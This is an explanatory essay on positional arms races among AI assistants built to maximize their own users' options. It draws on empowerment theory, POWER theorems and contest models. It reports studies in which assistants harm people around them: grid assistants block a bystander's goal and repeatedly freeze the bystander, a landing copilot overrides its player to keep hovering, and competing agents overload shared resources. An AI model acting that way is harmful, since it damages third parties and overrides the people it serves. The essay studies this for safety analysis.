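# Positional arms races among AI assistants that each maximize their own user's options

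## What does it mean to maximize a person's options, and which goods are positional?

In a positional arms race, people put more and more money or effort into gaining or keeping a rank, although one person can rise only if another falls. Economists have used the idea to explain long working hours and luxury spending. The same problem could arise with AI assistants, because some researchers propose building ones that expand a user's options without first finding out what the user wants. Many things that expand a person's options, such as a degree or larger savings than the neighbours have, do so partly because other people have less of them. This hardly matters if only one such assistant exists, but if millions each try to raise their own user's rank, the users might end up tired and ranked as they were before.

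Judging that worry takes two ideas: empowerment, which comes from information theory, and positional goods, which come from economics.

### Counting options in bits

In 2005 three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire wanted a measure of how well placed an animal or a robot is that nobody would have to redesign for each new task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the largest amount of information that its actions could carry into what it later senses. In symbols:

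E = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, and S is the state the agent senses after the last of them. I is mutual information, the number of bits one learns about S by knowing A. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions, so the measure depends on what the agent could do rather than what it actually does.

Mutual information is H(S) − H(S|A), the uncertainty about the later state minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the actions. If every action has a single certain outcome, H(S|A) is zero. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that empowerment is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A person in a hallway with eight doors to different rooms has log2(8) = 3 bits. If someone locks four of the doors, 2 bits remain. If the person instead gets a key to eight more rooms, the total rises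 to 4 bits, because each doubling of the reachable states adds one bit.

Empowerment depends on how many different outcomes an agent's actions can produce, so two doors into the same room count once. On an open grid, a robot that can step in four directions or stand still has 3,125 different five-move sequences, but they end on only 61 squares, so its empowerment is about 5.9 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 61). Chance also lowers empowerment. If a lift has eight buttons and a faulty controller picks the floor at random, the passenger may arrive at any of eight floors but has zero bits of empowerment, because the choice of button doesn't affect the floor.

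Klyubin and colleagues illustrated the idea with sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and money in a person's bank account, all of which give their owner more possibilities. They summed up the rule as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Status is valuable only relative to that of other chimpanzees, and the value of money is partly relative too, so their original examples already included positional goods. The condition "everything else being equal" matters a great deal once other people are also trying to widen their options.

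Having more options doesn't always get a person more of what they want. A choice of eight rooms is no use to someone who only wants the garden. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a world with a finite number of states, a highly empowered position guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown task if the possible tasks are spread evenly in all directions. If the likely tasks cluster, the position may not help at all. The paper also distinguishes potential empowerment, the most control an agent could exert from its position, from effective empowerment, the control it exerts through its current behavior. In the paper's example, a hiker on a summit has potential empowerment because many trails begin there, and shows effective empowerment by walking down one or another of them.

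### Helping without guessing the goal

The usual way to build a helpful machine is to have it infer the user's goal and work towards it. This goes wrong when the machine infers the wrong goal, or when the true goal isn't among the candidates it considers. *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed raising the user's empowerment instead. In its example, a robot controls several doors. A robot that guesses the person's goal may open door B when the person wanted C. An empowerment-maximizing robot opens both without needing to know where the person is going. It keeps two other doors shut because one is too small for the person and the other leads to the same place as C.

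The first test of the idea used a simulated person trapped by heavy blocks at the centre of a grid. When the goal-inference assistant had only two candidate goals and the right one was among them, it succeeded every time, in 2.6 steps on average. When the right one was missing, its success rate fell to 55 percent. Typically, it failed by pushing a block onto the true goal, leaving the person waiting beside it. The empowerment assistant, which did not guess the person's goal, succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps.

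Du and colleagues tested 20 human players on a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing site that the software copilot cannot see. Players succeeded 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one that received a bonus for the player's empowerment. The bonus was based on a rough proxy for empowerment, the spread of positions that the craft reached in ten random simulated flights. The copilot mostly helped by keeping the craft stable. But when the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because staying in the air keeps the craft's options open and landing uses them up.

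Sampling random futures is impractical in complex environments. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) therefore switched to effective empowerment and estimated it with neural networks that learn which later states tend to follow which actions. The method is named after these learned summaries of the future, called "successor representations". They tested it with simulated cooks in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random and 5 for the 2020 method. The paper also includes a theorem linking empowerment to the reward that people obtain, but it assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states and that the horizon is long. The researchers acknowledge at the end that empowerment can conflict with a person's aims. For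 example, a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places, but people don't want an assistant that talks them out of having one.

A year later, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models by training coding assistants. Boilerplate is predictable, so typing it reveals little about how the program will turn out. The assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To build training data without user ratings, the researchers cut existing programs at random places and had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose likelihood stayed above a threshold.

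In their double-blind study, 18 people worked on a Python problem with two assistants in turn. One was a small model that had gone through this training. The other was the same model without it, with its suggestions cut off at 20 tokens (word fragments). Fourteen of the 18 (78 percent) said they would rather use the trained one in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants accepted 8.08 percent of the trained model's suggestions and 6.18 percent of the other's. But the trained model made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333, so people accepted slightly fewer from it in total, roughly 17 against 21. This is decent evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops at the right point. The study did not measure whether anyone's options grew, and all the problems came from competitive programming.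 Ellis and colleagues call the method a proof of concept.

So empowerment is a research objective, and companies usually train assistants in another way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual process. A model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then tune it on human feedback, often through a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and increasingly on synthetic data generated from written specifications or "constitutions". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's assistant Claude critiques and revises its own answers against such a document during training. Sharma and colleagues' outline contains no term for the user's empowerment in the information-theoretic sense. They use the word to describe whether a user's beliefs are accurate and whether the user's judgments and actions fit the user's own values. The conference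 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes its results as the first, to its authors' knowledge, in a real setting. A company could still be using such an objective, since companies do not publish everything about their training. But for now, a race among empowerment-maximizing assistants is a question about a possible design. Part of the argument may carry over to any assistant that a company trains only to please its own user.

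### Rank, places and signals

Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), a book about why growing economies disappoint the people in them. Growth can supply everyone with more food and more cars, but it cannot give everyone a better job than most people have. His definition covers any good, job or social relationship that is scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or that crowding spoils, such as a seat on the board or a house in a quiet suburb. The idea explains how the first graduate in a family can have far more schooling than a grandfather who left after high school, and still rank lower among applicants for the job the grandfather had.

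Robert Frank, an American economist, uses a narrower notion, in which people value a positional good for its quality relative to what others have. He also named the mechanism that makes such goods a social problem, the positional externality, which is the loss that one person's gain in rank imposes on those who are overtaken. The person who gains rank does not bear that loss, just as a factory owner may not bear the harm from the factory's smoke, and so puts too much effort into rising. A common example is the medieval towers of San Gimignano in Tuscany. Leading families built about eighty of them to display power, not to live in. Each taller tower made the others less impressive, and if every family had added ten metres, the towers would have used much more stone without changing the families' ranking.

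Writers on the subject often run together three different things, and the differences matter for what an assistant can achieve.

Sometimes people want rank itself. A class of thirty has only one first place, however hard the students study and whatever technology they use. Almost the only way to create more first places is to open a new contest, as when the Olympic Games add a sport.

In other cases people compete for a fixed number of places. Applicants to a medical school with 100 places compete to get in, but the medicine they learn there is just as useful whatever the rejected applicants are doing. If all applicants try harder, the school still admits 100 of them. The extra effort may change which 100, and that has some value if the keener or abler ones get in. Unlike a first rank, places can often grow in number, since someone can found another medical school, but the land on a particular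 stretch of coast is limited.

A signal is a visible act or credential that takes money or effort to acquire and from which others infer a hidden quality, as employers infer ability from a diploma in Michael Spence's signaling model. No law limits how many people can hold one, but employers can't infer who is able from a credential that everyone holds. Before that point, a signal can help employers find people who suit the work, though its value to the holder still depends on who else has it.

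Most goods that matter in life are only partly positional. A degree may teach a person to design bridges, which is useful even if everyone learns it, but it also moves that person ahead of others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a degree is worth 10 to someone who alone obtains it, with 6 coming from skill and 4 from getting ahead. If everyone obtains it, each person keeps only the 6. If the degree costs 7, it looks worth buying to each student, but all of them end up worse off. If it costs 5, they all end up better off. We therefore learn little from calling education "positional" unless we know how large each part is.

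Savings divide in a similar way. Money set aside for a broken boiler or three months without work is just as useful whatever the neighbours have saved. But when ten families want the only house for sale on a street, what each family's savings can buy depends on what the other nine have saved. If all ten save an extra 20,000, the most likely result is a higher price. A bank balance doesn't distinguish between these two uses, and neither does empowerment, which counts a reachable state the same whether or not reaching it excludes someone else.

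### Eight applicants, one post

The experiments with empowering assistants had little chance to encounter this. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that earlier work concentrated on one assistant and one user. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) likewise notes that the empowerment literature does not account for aggregation across several people. Yang and colleagues added a bystander, a person affected by an assistant that serves someone else, but their assistant estimated its user's empowerment by assuming that the bystander moved at random. Real rivals respond to what others do, and they may have assistants of their own.

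We therefore need to distinguish measured options from realized options. Measured options are what one person could reach, according to the metric, if everyone else's behaviour stayed the same. Realized options are what people can actually reach once everyone has acted. (This differs from the contrast between potential and effective empowerment, which concerns a single agent's own behaviour.) POWER, a related measure that averages a player's best expected result over many possible goals, also holds the other players' behaviour fixed.

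A small calculation shows how much the two can differ. Eight equally good applicants want one post, and the employer draws lots among the best applications. Each person can apply or not, and an application succeeds one time in eight. Because applying usually doesn't change the outcome, this choice is worth only about 0.07 of a bit. Now suppose one applicant's assistant considers polishing the application until it is certain to beat the other seven as they stand. The user could then take the post or decline it at will, which makes two reachable states and one full bit. By the assistant's own measure this is an excellent move, but the other seven assistants find it too. Once all eight applications are equally polished, the employer draws lots again, and each applicant is back at 0.07 of a bit after spending time or money on polish.

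The example is loaded because there is only one post, which can't be duplicated, and the polishing teaches the applicants nothing. If the assistants had taught them a skill they could use elsewhere, some of the gain would have remained even if everyone learned it. But no assistant malfunctioned or tried to harm the other applicants. If much of what people want is more like the post than the skill, could every assistant succeed by its own measure while nobody gains?

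## Can every user's options grow at the same time?

Every user's options can sometimes grow at the same time. When a city opens a library, everyone who lives there can read more, and one reader's gain takes very little away from the others. But counting each person's options separately and adding up the results is a mistake, because each count assumes that everyone else keeps doing what they were doing.

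In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen examined whether workers under capitalism have to sell their labour. Some workers got out, for instance by saving up and opening a corner shop. Cohen argued that there were more such openings than workers trying to take them, so each worker was free to leave. But there were far too few openings for the whole class, so each could leave only as long as most of the others didn't.

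Cohen imagined ten people locked in a room with one key. Any of them could use it to leave, but the door would shut for good after letting one person out. As long as nobody has taken the key, each person could leave, even though all ten could not.

Measuring options in bits gives the same result. Each of the ten can bring about two outcomes, staying or leaving, which makes one bit per person and ten in total. But the group can bring about only eleven outcomes, since either nobody leaves or one of the ten does, and that is log2(11), or about 3.5 bits. If each person had a separate door, the group would have 1,024 possible outcomes, which is exactly ten bits. So adding up each person's bits gives the group's total when people can use their options independently, and otherwise gives too high a number.

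A shortage of this kind doesn't always hurt anyone. In another of Cohen's examples, a hotel with a hundred guests provides a coach with forty seats, and only thirty guests want to go. All thirty get a seat, even though the coach could not have taken all hundred. When the philosopher George Brenkert challenged the claim about workers, Cohen defended it in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (1985) by arguing similarly that there are more exits than people trying to use them.

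That depends on how many people try, and assistants could change how many do. Suppose each of the hundred guests has an empowerment-maximizing assistant. A reserved seat is an option whether or not the guest likes coach trips, so all hundred assistants sign their guests up. If the hotel then draws lots, the thirty guests who wanted to go get, on average, twelve of the 40 seats between them. The other 28 go to guests who didn't want the trip and may well not use their seats.

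### A theorem about total POWER

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) proves a theorem about the gap between what each player could get individually and what all players can get at the same time. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, had earlier proved that in many settings the best strategies for most goals involve gaining power.

To say how well someone could do in a group project, one has to assume something about the teammates. If they follow every order, the person can get the best result there is. If they sabotage everything, the person gets very little. Stavrianos instead held the teammates' behaviour fixed at whatever it currently is:

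POWER = E [ max R(a) ]

Here R(a) is the reward a player can expect from action a if the other players keep their current strategies. The maximum is over the player's possible actions, and E is the average over the goals the player might have.

The theorem concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number, as when people compete for shares of a fixed prize. In such a game, the players' POWER adds up to at least that number. The total equals it only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing just their own strategy.

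The proof starts with a single player. The best reward this player could get against the others' present strategies is at least as large as the reward from the player's present strategy, because that strategy is one of the choices. So each player's POWER is at least as large as the reward that player actually expects. If we add these up over all the players, total POWER is at least as large as the total expected reward, which in a constant-sum game is the constant. The two totals are equal only if everyone is already playing a best response for every goal they might have, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

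A chess game between two beginners shows how the total can exceed the constant. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and black wins ties, the rewards always sum to zero. Either beginner could win by playing well enough against the other, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2, although they can't both win. As they improve, the total falls towards zero. Stavrianos explained in the discussion below the post that a player who improves gains no POWER, because POWER is already based on that player's best move. But the opponent loses some, because there are fewer mistakes to exploit.

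### Two people, one prize

In a smaller game that is closer to real credentials, two people compete for a prize worth 1, and each chooses a low or a high credential. The person with the higher credential wins, and they split the prize if their credentials are equal.

| Credentials | What each person gets | Each person's POWER | Total POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One low, one high | 0 and 1 | ½ and 1 | 1½ |
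| Both high | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 |

When both credentials are low, either person could switch to the high one and win outright, so each has a POWER of 1. When both are high, neither can do better than keep the high credential and take half the prize. Only this case is a Nash equilibrium, and its total POWER equals the value of the prize. With a hundred competitors, total POWER would fall from 100 to 1 as they all moved from low to high.

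In the middle row, the person who stayed low has lost half of their POWER without doing anything, and the person who moved up has no more than before. In a one-shot game like this, a player's own move never changes that player's POWER. So POWER can track the race, but it can't be the motive for joining it. A person joins for the prize, and an empowerment-maximizing assistant can join for what its user could do once they have the credential, as with the eight applicants for one post.

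The person's empowerment, or channel capacity, is the same number of bits in the first row and the last. Suppose a coin flip settles ties, and the outcome that counts is whether the person wins. Against a rival with a low credential, the person wins for certain with a high credential and half the time with a low one. Against a rival with a high credential, the person wins half the time with a high credential and loses for certain with a low one. In both cases, one choice has a certain result and the other leads to a coin flip. Empowerment is calculated at its maximum, which occurs when the person makes the choice that leads to the coin flip 40 percent of the time. The rarer result then occurs 20 percent of the time, which gives 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The coin accounts for 0.40 of those bits, which leaves 0.32 bits, or log2(1.25), of empowerment in both cases.

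The number of bits stays the same as both people go from low to high, because a choice between losing and a coin toss carries as many bits as a choice between a coin toss and winning. POWER halves because it accounts for how good the outcomes are.

It would be tempting to call the drop in total POWER the damage done by the race, but that's wrong too. Both people expect half the prize at the start and half at the end, and they could never both have used their POWER of 1. Two variations show that the drop can go with either a gain or a loss:

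- The high credential also teaches a skill worth 0.3. Total POWER falls from 2.6 to 1.6, but each person goes from getting 0.5 to getting 0.8.
- The high credential teaches nothing and costs 0.2. Total POWER falls from 1.6 to 0.6, and each person goes from getting 0.5 to getting 0.3.

Total POWER falls by exactly 1 in both cases, but people end up better off in one and worse off in the other. We can only tell the cases apart by looking at what people get.

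If the measure instead assumed the worst about the rival, each person's figure would be ½ throughout, which is the right answer in this game. Outside a contest, though, that assumption is far too pessimistic, because most teammates don't try to undermine each other. Assuming the worst also wouldn't stop the race, because a person is still better off with the high credential when the rival does their worst.

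### How far the theorem reaches

One reader commented below Stavrianos's post that the result seemed "pretty obvious", because when one player plays better in a game with fixed stakes, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected total POWER to stay constant in such games and didn't believe the theorem at first. The reader then reread the text and realized they had taken POWER to mean whether a player will win, when it means how well the player could do with everything else fixed.

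The critic was right that the mathematics is slight. But the misreading is easy to make, and a designer who mistook each user's measured options for that user's prospects would make it on a large scale.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only constant-sum games, where the players have nothing to gain together. The main step of the proof shows that total POWER is at least the total that the players actually get, with equality at a Nash equilibrium. That step holds in any game, but the constant-sum condition is needed to keep the total the players get from growing. If that total can grow, as when a credential teaches a useful skill, everyone's realized options may improve together.

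At the opposite extreme, all players want the same thing, so their goals don't conflict, but they still have to coordinate. Stavrianos suspected that total POWER would then be as high as if each player could dictate what everyone does, but this requires the players to coordinate on the best outcome. Suppose two friends want to meet. Meeting in the park is worth 2 to each of them, meeting at the station is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing. If each expects the other at the station, both will go there, and each has a POWER of 1 although 2 was possible. An assistant could double the POWER of each by sending one message to both.

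Jobs, houses and degrees lie somewhere between these extremes, and Stavrianos left open how quickly POWER becomes scarce as people's goals diverge. Turner pointed out that the definition also leaves out the advantage of committing first, because it holds the other players' strategies fixed. In a game of chicken, for example, a driver who tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

### One assistant and a bystander

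We can't tell from this how often helping one person leaves another worse off. To study that, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes, and contains a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each follow a planned route to their own goal, score a point on arrival and get a new goal somewhere else. The assistant learns by trial and error.

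The researchers trained assistants with two objectives, maximizing the user's empowerment over the next three moves and inferring the user's goal to help the user reach it. They never rewarded the assistant for anything that happened to the bystander. After training, they counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have had beside an assistant that acted at random.

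They also proved a theorem about when this happens. Call a move a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, counting later effects as well as immediate ones. Let η be how much more often the trained assistant makes such moves than the random one does, let δ be the least that each of them costs the bystander, and let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. The bystander loses on balance if

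η × δ > ε

This does little more than restate that the losses outweigh the gains. But it emphasizes how often the assistant uses its chances to gain at the bystander's expense, rather than how many such chances the grid contains.

For the experiment, the researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability. This is the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment (the paper's own table has "user" in its caption where it means the bystander):

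| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could be due to chance for the two weakest assistants, but it is far too large for chance to explain for the two strongest.

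Yang and colleagues then looked at sample runs from the layouts where bystanders fared worst. An assistant that could only push boxes shoved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull sometimes arranged the boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it. In a layout where the bystander started boxed into a corner, the assistant that could move any box left the bystander there, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user.

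More capability didn't always mean more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help its user, so it has less need to get in anyone else's way. As for freezing, they think a goal-inferring assistant freezes the bystander to stop movements it treats as interference. The empowerment-maximizing assistant already expects the bystander to move randomly, so it has less reason to stop those movements. These explanations are plausible, but they are hypotheses drawn from a handful of runs.

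Yang and colleagues describe disempowerment as a general phenomenon, but I would make a weaker claim about the empowerment maximizers. The paper's definition counts any drop in the bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander purely by chance would disempower them in around 50 percent of layouts. The two weakest assistants are close to that figure. With the two strongest, bystanders kept or gained empowerment in about 70 percent of layouts, which suggests that clearing boxes away for one person often clears them for the other.

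Some of the fall from 56 to 27 percent may come from the baseline, a random assistant with the same abilities as the trained one. In the last condition, the random assistant presumably freezes the bystander now and then for no reason, so a trained assistant that seldom freezes anyone compares favorably. The layouts aren't a neutral sample either, since the program that generates them looks for starting positions where boxes can hem the user in. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often such harm would occur outside the grid.

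The main limitation of Yang and colleagues' study, when applied to a positional arms race, is that it has only one assistant and a bystander who follows a fixed planning rule whatever the assistant does. They state that theirs is not an equilibrium analysis, and they measured the harm that helping one person does to a bystander who doesn't try to counter it.

### When several agents compete

No published experiment seems to have given rival users their own empowerment-maximizing assistants. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with simulations of agents that each maximize their own empowerment. In the simplest case, an elastic cord joins the tips of two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own. When one agent was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, while the cord held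 the weaker agent's pendulum down. When the agents were about equally strong, both pendulums could get upright together, though each agent generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent had.

Their method treats the other agents' actions as noise that blurs the effect of one's own. A simplified version of the formula shows what this does to a race. Imagine two people talking at once in a noisy room, each trying to reach a different listener, and each listener hearing both voices equally well. If P is the strength of one speaker's voice, Q the strength of the other's, and the background noise has strength 1, the first speaker's capacity is

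½ log2(1 + P / (1 + Q))

With both voices at strength 1, each speaker has 0.29 bits. If one speaker goes up to 10, that speaker has 1.29 bits and the other drops to 0.06. If both go up to 10, each has 0.47, and at 100 each has 0.50. Both gain a little at first by drowning out the background noise, but as long as they are equally loud, neither can get past half a bit. The problem shows up in the bits here, unlike in the game with one prize, because the rival's effort makes one's own actions less effective instead of only changing which outcomes are at stake.

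Shah and colleagues also found that a whole group could keep its options, using a simulated flock of 125 agents that each steered their own heading. Under the ordinary flocking rule, which turns each agent towards its neighbours' heading, average empowerment fell steadily as the flock lined up. When every agent maximized its own empowerment instead, the average stayed much higher, and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The agents in this simulation were not competing for a fixed supply of options. Salge and colleagues reviewed older simulations of selfish empowerment maximizers and described outcomes that ranged from zero-sum to good for everyone, depending on the scenario.

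In these simulations, the agent most like an assistant is one that maximizes another agent's empowerment. A weak pendulum connected by the cord to such a helper got upright in conditions where it couldn't have alone. But when a flock of 100 agents served a single leader, the leader gained empowerment and the others gave up their own freedom of direction.

Competition can also shrink the total. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which five AI agents request computing power from a shared server. Each may ask for between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to more than 20, the server cuts everyone back steeply. When all five ask for 8, each receives 2, half of what each would have received if all had asked for 4. Yet with the others' requests held fixed, an agent always gets more by asking for 8. If the other four ask for 4, an agent that asks for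 8 gets about 5.6 instead of 4. If the other four ask for 8, an agent that asks for 4 gets only about 1.2 instead of 2.

How scarce a resource is makes a large difference. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete over hundreds of rounds for a resource with room for between one and six of them. In each round, each agent either tried to use the resource or held back. When there was room for fewer than about half, agents that learned from experience and ran on a mix of models overloaded the resource more often than the simplest agents did. With more room, they hardly ever overloaded it. With room for only one, the most elaborate population, whose agents could also form groups, overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds.

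The comparison favors the simplest agents, though, because Johnson gave them a sensible rationing rule that the others lacked. Each one tries for access with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. With one place and seven agents, this rule overloads the system in about 26 percent of rounds. Johnson also reports that some agents in the elaborate population "won" 84 percent of the time while the system was failing. But in an overloaded round the points go to the agents that held back, so these agents mostly won by staying out. The models were also tiny by present standards, with at most 410 million parameters, although Johnson cites a test of the same game in which larger commercial models did worse.

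Evidence from real users is also missing. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, but they examined each one in isolation and left to future work the question of how users may disempower other users through AI. If Claude improves one applicant's cover letter, the transcript contains nothing about the other applicants.

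## How would the race run, and would assistants push harder than people do?

We have no experiment on rival assistants, so we have to start from a model. The usual one is the Tullock contest, devised by the economist Gordon Tullock. Several people compete for one prize, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's total effort. The losers can't recover the effort they put in.

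### Ten people and one prize

Suppose ten equally able people want a job worth 100 to each of them, and each unit of effort reduces a person's payoff by 1. If nobody made any effort, the employer would draw lots, and each person's one-in-ten chance would be worth 10.

But when nobody else is trying, a little effort wins the job, so people will try. Let x be one person's effort, Y the others' total effort, V the value of the prize and c the cost of a unit of effort. On average, the person nets

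V × x / (x + Y) − c × x

A small extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning by Y / (x + Y)². The person keeps adding effort until V times that gain has fallen to c. Since all n people are equally able, they end up making the same effort, so Y is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. Putting this into V × Y / (x + Y)² = c gives

x = V(n − 1) / (n²c)

*Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) gives the same formula for a prize of 1 and notes that the equilibrium is unique. If ten people compete for a job worth 100, each puts in 100 × 9 / 100 = 9 units of effort. Each person's one-in-ten chance at the job is worth 10, which leaves a net gain of 1. Their combined effort is 90, or 90% of the job's value.

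Now one of them gets an assistant that halves the cost of effort. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) has a formula for contests between unequal people. Under it, the assisted person goes from 9 units of effort to about 50, wins 53 percent of the time and nets 27.7. The other nine cut back to about 5 units each and net only 0.28, which gives them a good reason to want assistants too.

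| People with an assistant | Effort of each assisted person | Each assisted person nets | Each unassisted person nets | All ten net in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 10 |
| One | 49.9 | 27.7 | 0.28 | 30.2 |
| Two | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Three | 44.4 | 11.1 | 0 | 33.3 |
| Five | 32 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| All ten | 18 | 1 | – | 10 |

Once two people have assistants, the other eight stop competing. The third person to get one goes from netting nothing to netting 11.1, while the first two lose more than half of what they had. Everyone who joins later also gains, until all ten have assistants and each is back to netting 1. Each person then makes twice as much effort as at the start, but each unit costs half as much, so each still spends 9. The group does best when exactly two people have assistants, but only because the other eight don't compete and get nothing.

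Each person spends c × x = V(n − 1) / n², which doesn't depend on c. So in this model, making effort cheaper for everyone doesn't help anyone. If the assistants charged a fee of 0.5, all ten people would end up with half of what they had before. They would still pay it, because a person without an assistant would get nothing.

The measured options look much better than that. If the other nine stayed at 9 units each, halving one person's costs would raise that person's net gain from 1 to 13.2. If all ten assistants made this forecast, the improvements they predicted would total 122, but the realized improvement would be zero.

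*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026) models the same kind of race in academic publishing, where AI makes it easier to polish a manuscript and authors use up part of the benefit of publication by trying to out-polish each other. How hard they compete depends on how carefully reviewers read, and AI also makes it easier for reviewers to produce something that only looks like a review.

The shape of the cost matters more than its level. For most people the tenth hour of exam preparation in a day is much harder than the first. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) shows that if the cost of effort rises as x to the power γ, equal contestants waste this share of the prize:

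(n − 1) / (γn)

When ten people compete for a prize worth 100 and each unit of effort has the same cost (γ = 1), competing uses up 90 percent of the prize's value and each person nets 1. If the cost per unit rises as people do more (γ = 2), competing uses up 45 percent and each person nets 5.5. People are therefore better off in the race because they get tired. An assistant that writes the fortieth application as easily as the first removes this protection, and could bring everyone from 5.5 down to 1 even if it counted every cost correctly.

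A ceiling on useful effort does the opposite. Suppose effort beyond 18 units doesn't improve an application, and assistants cut the cost per unit to 0.1. All ten people put in 18 units, spend 1.8 each and net 8.2. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research funding applications, which people associate with AI, and suggests that AI could bring the cost of effort close to zero. Researchers might benefit if funders limit the number and length of proposals, but without a limit they could just write more.

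### When an assistant undercounts effort

So far, the assistants have counted their users' costs correctly. Suppose each one counts only a fraction w of the true cost. It then acts as though a unit of effort cost w × c, and the formula becomes

x = V(n − 1) / (n²wc)

If every assistant counts only half the cost of effort, each user makes 18 units of effort, the same as when effort actually cost half as much. But each unit now costs the full 1, so each user spends 18 on a chance worth 10 and loses 8.

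A small error can do harm. Users break even when w = (n − 1) / n, so with ten people, assistants that miss a tenth of the cost wipe out the whole gain. With a hundred people, missing one percent is enough.

A user might still want an assistant that counts only half the cost of its effort if nobody else had one. That assistant makes about 50 units of effort, and the nine rivals cut back to about 5 each. Its user wins 53 percent of the time, bears the full cost of 49.9, and nets 2.8 on average, compared with 1 when every assistant counts the full cost. The user gains only because the rivals cut back. If they stayed at 9 units each, the user would lose 9.9 on average. This is the advantage of committing first, as in the game of chicken.

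If all ten users could set w for their own assistants, and everyone could see the settings, the equilibrium would be about 0.91 and each user would net about 0.12. So users who understood their situation would want assistants that are slightly too aggressive, and would be worse off as a result, but they wouldn't choose a w of one half. An error that large would have to come from the assistant's objective.

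### What an empowerment measure can see

Klyubin and colleagues' formula for empowerment includes actions and later states, but not how hard the actions are. Effort or expense counts only if it leaves the user with fewer options when empowerment is measured. Tuition fees count because the user can no longer spend that money on something else, but a free evening given up in March doesn't if the measurement is in December, because it doesn't reduce the number of things the user can do then.

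Suppose half the burden of each unit of effort is money, and the other half is tiredness and missed evenings that are over by the time the assistant measures the user's options. The assistant then counts only half the burden, which is the case where each user nets −8. This translation is rough, since contest payoffs are sums of values while empowerment is measured in bits, but it shows how an assistant could undercount effort without any fault in its software.

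How much the assistant misses depends on how far ahead it looks. An assistant that looks three moves ahead, like the ones in Yang and colleagues' grids, would give no value to a degree and wouldn't race for one. If it looked a few years ahead, it would count the degree but not the exhaustion along the way. If it looked decades ahead, it would also count lasting damage to the user's health, which reduces their options for the rest of their life, but it would still give almost no weight to temporary misery.

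Jacob Cannell made the best-known case for a long horizon in the 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. Cannell concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of what people value, because "it simply needs to empower us." Cannell's list of what such an AI would help people get includes social status, which is positional. Cannell expects competition for resources to push future minds towards such goals anyway, so an AI that helps with them would be going along with that pressure. But the ten applicants face competitive pressure too, and it leaves each of them with 1 instead of 10.

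Cannell argues mathematically that the best plan for empowerment and the best plan for a person's real values become the same as the discount factor approaches 1. The discount factor is how much next year matters compared with this year. At 0.9, this year gets 10 percent of the total weight of this and all future years, and at 0.99 it gets 1 percent. An assistant that uses 0.99 for a user whose own factor is 0.9 therefore gives a miserable year now about a tenth of the weight that the user does.

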